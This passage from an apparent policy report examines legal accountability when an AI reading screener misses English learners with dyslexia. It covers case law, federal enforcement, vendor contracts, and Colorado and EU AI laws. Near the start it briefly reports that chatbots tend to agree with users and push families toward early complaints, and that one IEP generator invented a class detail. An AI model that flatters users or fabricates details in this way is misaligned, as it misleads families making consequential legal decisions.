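CADRE's *A Parent's Guide to Using AI for Advocacy In Special Education* (2026) recommends using AI to prepare, for example by learning terms, listing questions for a meeting and practising how to raise a concern. It warns that chatbots tend to agree with the user and can push a family toward formal complaints too early, and it advises parents not to let AI decide whether to file. The Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the IEP Process* adds that a chatbot may cite another state's law, which could cause a family to miss a filing deadline because deadlines differ by state.

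CADRE also tells parents not to paste an IEP or evaluation report into a chatbot, because the company may store it. This is sensible advice for protecting a child's privacy, but it leaves parents with less help than the school. Caleb's psychologist can upload his whole file under a district contract and have the software explain it. If his parents follow the guide, they can only ask a chatbot what "emotional disturbance" means and what questions to raise about it at the meeting.

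## Who is answerable when the tool errs?

Rosa, the six-year-old whose dyslexia a speech-scored screener missed, is unlikely to be the only such child. Suppose her state requires every school to use that screener in first grade, and 600 of the state's 6,000 first-grade English learners have a reading disability. If the screener finds 80% of reading disabilities among children who grew up speaking English but only 60% among English learners, it will miss 240 of those 600 children, 120 more than if it worked equally well for both groups.

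Their families could look to four parties for a remedy.

| Party | Main legal duty | Who can enforce it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | Meet licensing standards | Licensing authority, employer | Discipline |
| District | Find, evaluate and serve disabled children | Parents, state, federal agencies | Extra teaching, sometimes money |
| State | Make sure districts comply | Federal agencies, sometimes parents | Corrective plan, court order, loss of funds |
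| Vendor | Keep its contract, advertise honestly, protect data | The buyer, consumer protection agencies | Repairs, refunds, penalties |

### The professional

Nobody signs a screener's rating, and a psychologist becomes involved only if the school evaluates Rosa later and the report cites the low rating as evidence that she has no disability.

Even then, her parents would have little chance of winning a suit against the psychologist personally. IDEA places its duties on states and school districts, and American courts have mostly refused to hear claims that a school taught or classified a child negligently. In *Hoffman v. Board of Education* (1979), a New York psychologist gave an IQ test that relied on spoken answers to a kindergartner with a speech defect. The boy scored 74, one point below the cutoff that would have kept him out of classes for the "retarded". The psychologist recommended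 testing him again within two years, but the school never did. The boy had normal intelligence, yet he stayed in such classes for over a decade. A jury awarded him $750,000, and an appeals court cut this to $500,000. New York's highest court then threw out the award by four votes to three because it did not want judges second-guessing educators' decisions.

A licensing authority can discipline a psychologist who relies on a tool she doesn't understand. This may make other psychologists more careful, but it doesn't help Rosa with reading.

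### The district

The district has the greatest duty to Rosa. Child Find requires it to look for children like her, whichever software the state has chosen, and it cannot pass that duty to a vendor. But federal courts often excuse a district that misses a child unless its staff overlooked clear signs of a disability or had no rational reason for not evaluating. The low-risk rating would probably excuse the district in first grade, but not if Rosa still can't read simple words in either language at the end of second grade.

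The usual remedy is compensatory education, which is extra teaching to make up for what the child should have had. If Rosa missed three hours of specialist reading lessons a week for two 36-week school years, a simple count gives 216 hours. Some courts instead ask how much teaching she would need to catch up to where she would have been. In *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order for 888 hours of dyslexia tutoring for a Tennessee student who had finished high school with good grades but could not read.

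Families generally cannot recover damages under IDEA, but they can seek them under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which bar disability discrimination. The Supreme Court has recently made this easier.

*Perez v. Sturgis Public Schools* (2023) concerned a deaf student whose school gave him aides who did not know sign language. The school told his parents he was on track to graduate, then told them months before graduation that he would not get a diploma. He settled his IDEA complaint for extra schooling and sued under the ADA for damages. The lower courts dismissed the suit because he had not completed the IDEA process. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he didn't have to, because that process could not award damages. Rosa's parents could therefore sue for money without a hearing first, but they would still need one to get tutoring.

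The second case, *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), concerned a Minnesota girl whose seizures kept her at home until noon. Her district refused to teach her in the evening, so she received 4.25 hours of instruction a day while other pupils had 6.5. She won 495 hours of compensatory education under IDEA (Weatherly, 2026, *Important Hot Topics in the World of Special Education Law*). The lower courts rejected her separate claim for damages because she had not shown that the district acted in bad faith or with gross misjudgment. The Supreme Court unanimously abolished this test, which the lower courts had applied only to school cases. Akins and Nooks (2026), in *Supreme Court Changes the Legal Playing Field for Students with Disabilities*, expect courts to require "deliberate indifference" instead, meaning that a district disregarded a known risk to a student's rights.

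A flaw nobody knew about would not meet that test, but the test might be met if teachers had told the district that Spanish-speaking children rated low-risk were reading badly, and the district did nothing. This gives districts an incentive not to audit their screeners, because a district that never audits is harder to sue for damages than one that audits and ignores the result. A state could remove that incentive by requiring audits.

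In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress under Section 504, and many lower courts have extended the ruling to the ADA. To win damages, Rosa's parents would also have to show discrimination because of her disability, and a district could answer that the screener's error had to do with her language.

### Unequal results by language

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, and officials have long applied it to the treatment of English learners. Federal regulations went further by also barring unjustified disparate impact, which is an unequal effect, even if unintended. The screener in the example has such an effect, because it misses 40% of disabled English learners and 20% of other disabled children.

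After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), only the government could enforce the disparate-impact rules. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025, and the Department of Education's repeal took effect on July 24, 2026.

The U.S. Department of Education argues that Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination, a point the Supreme Court called "beyond dispute" in *Sandoval*. In its announcement, the department also said the old rules let demographic data alone establish a violation, which overstates how they worked. Schools could defend an unequal policy by showing a good educational reason for it, and Catherine Lhamon, who ran the department's civil rights office under two presidents, says the office sometimes found no unjustified impact. Walsh and Sawchuk (2026), in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination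 Rules*, also quote a former official, Ray Li, who thinks the rules influenced districts even when nobody enforced them. If he is right, districts now have less reason to ask a vendor for results by group.

Civil rights groups object that the department skipped the usual public comment. The lawyers Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, expect a legal challenge.

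Proving intentional discrimination would be very hard. Under a 1979 Supreme Court decision, *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a plaintiff must show that officials adopted a policy in order to hurt a group, not just that they knew it would. Rosa has two better options. The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 requires states and districts to take "appropriate action" to overcome language barriers that keep pupils from taking an equal part in lessons. Families can sue under it, and a federal appeals court held in *Castañeda v. Pickard* (1981) that they need not prove intent. Nobody seems to have tried it against a reading screener. Some state laws also cover unequal effects. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, allows private suits of the kind that *Sandoval* ended in federal court.

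### The state that chose the tool

IDEA makes the state education department responsible for ensuring that every district complies. A state that requires all districts to use the same screener also makes a decision that would otherwise be theirs. If the tool fails English learners in every district, the state is therefore more answerable than any single district, although a district could still have acted on other signs.

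Texas is the nearest precedent. After the federal government found that the state's 8.5% target for special education was illegal, Texas had to plan how to find and evaluate the children its districts had passed over. A similar order would suit the 240 missed English learners because their families would not have to suspect a mistake first.

Families can also sue together, but these cases move slowly. In *D.L. v. District of Columbia*, parents sued in 2005 over preschoolers with disabilities whom the city, which acts as both state and school district, had failed to identify. A judge ordered the city to improve its search for such children in 2016, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2017, when a child who was four at the start of the case would have been about 16.

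### What federal enforcement is left

A faster remedy would need federal staff to investigate, and the offices that would do so have been in turmoil since early 2025.

The Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights had about 575 staff in the 2024 fiscal year. The department sent layoff notices to 299 of them in March 2025 and to 137 more that October, then withdrew the notices in January 2026 after months of litigation. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights* that the civil rights office received 9,269 complaints and opened 635 investigations between March 11 and September 23, 2025. The civil rights office resolved 7,072 complaints, about 90% of them by dismissal. The dismissal rate was already 81% in 2019–20, so the cuts don't explain the whole figure. K-12 Dive found only 177 resolution agreements in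 the department's database for 2025, compared with 518 earlier.

In June 2026 the administration announced that the Education Department's civil rights office would refer its complaints to the Justice Department. Klein (2026), in *Ed. Dept. Shifts Civil Rights to the Justice Dept*, reports that the Justice Department's education section has typically had about 40 lawyers and recently as few as half a dozen, according to former employees. The civil rights office received 22,687 complaints in the 2024 fiscal year, or more than 550 per lawyer if the section had 40. The administration's 2027 budget request would give the civil rights office 271 staff, down from 530 in 2025. The office still makes the final decision on whether to refer a case for enforcement, according to Debevoise's *Updates on the Trump Administration’s Continued Civil Rights Enforcement Against Universities* (2026).

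The Justice Department prefers cases that affect many students, as a faulty statewide screener would. Ken Marcus, who ran the civil rights office during part of the first Trump administration, told Klein that the Justice Department has "a bigger hammer". The civil rights office had also handled large cases, including a 2010 investigation that led Los Angeles to overhaul teaching for more than 150,000 English learners. But the Justice Department has dropped disparate impact and recently focused on other matters, such as how schools teach about gender identity. English learners whom a screener missed by accident are unlikely to be a priority.

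Federal supervision of IDEA is in a similar state. The special education office lost 121 of its 135 employees in October 2025, but the deal that ended the government shutdown reinstated them, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services agreed to handle IDEA grants, according to Disability Scoop's *Ed Department Strikes Deal To Offload Special Education* (2026). Kelly Rogers, then head of the special education office, assured advocates that the health department "is not taking over IDEA", according to NPR's *In private call, Education Dept. tried, but failed, to reassure disability advocates* (2026). NPR's *Special education head at Education Department abruptly resigns* (2026) reports that she resigned in September, a day before nearly all her staff were due to start working for the health department, and that the 2027 budget proposal would cut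 more than 80% of them.

*Turmoil in federal special education agency hits at a bad time* (Lord, 2026) notes that a Senate committee advanced a bill in August to keep the office where it was, but the bill would still need to pass both houses and could face a veto. None of this changes a district's duties under IDEA, but it does make federal officials less likely to notice a state whose screener misses English learners.

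### The vendor

The company whose software made the error has the fewest duties to Rosa. IDEA binds public agencies, and Title VI and Section 504 bind recipients of federal money. A company that sells to schools usually doesn't legally count as a recipient. In the employment case *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue a company whose software screened applications, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. But employment law expressly covers agents, and IDEA has no such provision.

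A negligence suit would be difficult because courts are reluctant to hear claims about schooling, and because the family must usually show that the fault more likely than not caused the harm. Of the 240 missed children, 120 would have been missed even if the screener had worked as well for English learners as for everyone else. On these figures alone, there is an even chance that the fault caused Rosa to be missed, which isn't enough. A recording of the software accepting words that she plainly misread would be much better evidence, if anyone had kept one.

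Government agencies can punish false advertising. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test put the figure at 53%. The company had to stop making the claim without evidence and tell customers about the order. Agencies could take similar action against a vendor that calls its screener unbiased without testing it, but this would not pay for tutoring for a student harmed by the screener's error.

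### What a contract can change

The contract is the remaining control over the vendor, and vendors usually write the first draft. Typical software terms make the customer responsible for every decision and cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. Suppose a district pays $15 for each of 600 pupils, or $9,000 a year. Rosa's 216 hours of tutoring at $60 an hour would cost $12,960, so the cap would not cover tutoring for even one missed child. If the state bought the software, the district may have no contract with the vendor.

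The Federation of American Scientists points out that thousands of districts negotiate separately with vendors that know far more than they do. It wants states to write model contract clauses for all districts. Its memo covers three of the five contract terms that would matter most here and parts of the other two.

| Term | What the vendor would promise | In the federation's memo? |
|---|---|---|
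| Validation by group | Error rates for English learners and other groups, with the tester named | Yes, where such figures exist |
| Audit access | Independent evaluators may check performance | Yes |
| Notice of updates | Warning before the scoring changes, with results from both versions | Only yearly performance updates |
| Deletion of data | No training on children's data without parents' consent, and certified deletion when the contract ends | Yes |
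| Indemnity | Payment of the district's costs when a scoring fault causes them | Only vendor liability for negligent data breaches |

Validating the screener separately for each group would help most because it happens before any child is tested. A state that knew sensitivity was 80% for one group and 60% for the other could have refused the screener or required a second check for English learners. With notice of updates, the state would know when to check again. The deletion clause should exempt each child's scores and the software version, which a family may need as evidence after the recordings are deleted.

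Indemnity would give the vendor a financial reason to find its own faults. It could also lead the vendor to raise its price, or to declare that the tool is not meant for English learners, which would leave those students with no screening. An indemnity helps only if the vendor can pay. AllHere, a startup that built a chatbot for the Los Angeles schools, went bankrupt in 2024, so a contract should also require insurance. A family normally can't enforce any of these clauses because it is not a party to the contract.

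The federation also asks districts to tell affected families about serious AI failures within a short period, such as 48 to 72 hours. Of the memo's proposals, this would help Rosa's parents most directly, since they don't know that anything went wrong. The federation admits that the memo does not fully examine IDEA or the particular risks to English learners.

### Laws written for AI

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination in 2024. As passed, it covers systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including decisions about educational opportunity. Developers and users of these systems must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, which includes unequal effects on protected groups such as people with limited English proficiency. Users must also assess the system's impact, tell people about the system, and offer an explanation and an appeal after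 an adverse decision. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. It applies to those "doing business" in Colorado, which clearly includes vendors but less clearly includes school districts.

Mian and Obinna, Georgetown students writing mainly for state attorneys general, tested two IEP generators in *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*. They concluded that the products might not meet the Colorado law's requirements for risk assessment, documentation and disclosure. They never got the same plan twice from identical input, and one product invented a fifth-grade class when the user left the grade blank. They expected the law to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, while working on a narrower version. A Colorado family should therefore check which text is in force before relying on the 2024 one.

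Other states have mostly issued guidance. In a February letter, Douglas (2026), the special education director at the Illinois State Board of Education, reminded districts of their duties in writing IEPs and told them to review their AI policies to avoid violating pupils' rights. The letter cites the rules on IEPs but not those on evaluations, so it doesn't help a child who hasn't been evaluated. In *Addressing the Void of AI Policies in Education*, Shin, Deniz and colleagues (2026) found that only two of 12 American policy documents on AI in education from 2015 to 2025 specifically addressed learning disabilities, and one of those was a court decision in the Tennessee tutoring case.

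The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI that evaluates learning outcomes or assesses what level of education a person should receive, which probably includes a reading screener. The vendor must check its training data for bias, document the system's accuracy, and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. A school must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to overrule the software, and must tell families that it is using the system. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can demand an explanation of the AI's role in it.

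These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. Even then, the right to an explanation will apply only to decisions, and a school that does nothing after a low-risk rating could say it made no decision. The Act lets regulators fine vendors up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but it gives families no damages. A separate EU directive extends product liability to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not lost schooling.

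### Is existing law enough?

People who think existing law is enough can point out that the district already owes Rosa an evaluation and, if it wrongly failed to give her one, extra teaching, and that it can't avoid these duties by blaming software. The San Diego hearing shows that a judge can reject a careless eligibility decision without any rule about AI. Special AI laws can also lead to disputes about which tools they cover, as New York City's hiring law did. IDEA avoids those disputes because it applies to whatever a school uses.

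This argument is convincing for a child like Caleb, whose parents have a report to dispute. It is much weaker for the 240 English learners the screener missed. If the parents of 12 of them asked for hearings in 12 districts, each hearing officer would see one struggling reader and perhaps one low-risk rating, and none would learn that the screener misses 40% of such children. A federal agency could once have looked for that pattern under the disparate-impact rules, but those rules are gone and the agency now has few staff for such work.

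New liability for vendors would help only if families could prove which errors the software caused, and they mostly can't. A state law would do more if it required independent validation of the software for English learners before purchase, yearly checks on unflagged children, and notice to families when a check finds a fault. It would also help existing law work, because a district that has read the results can no longer say it had no reason to suspect Rosa's disability.
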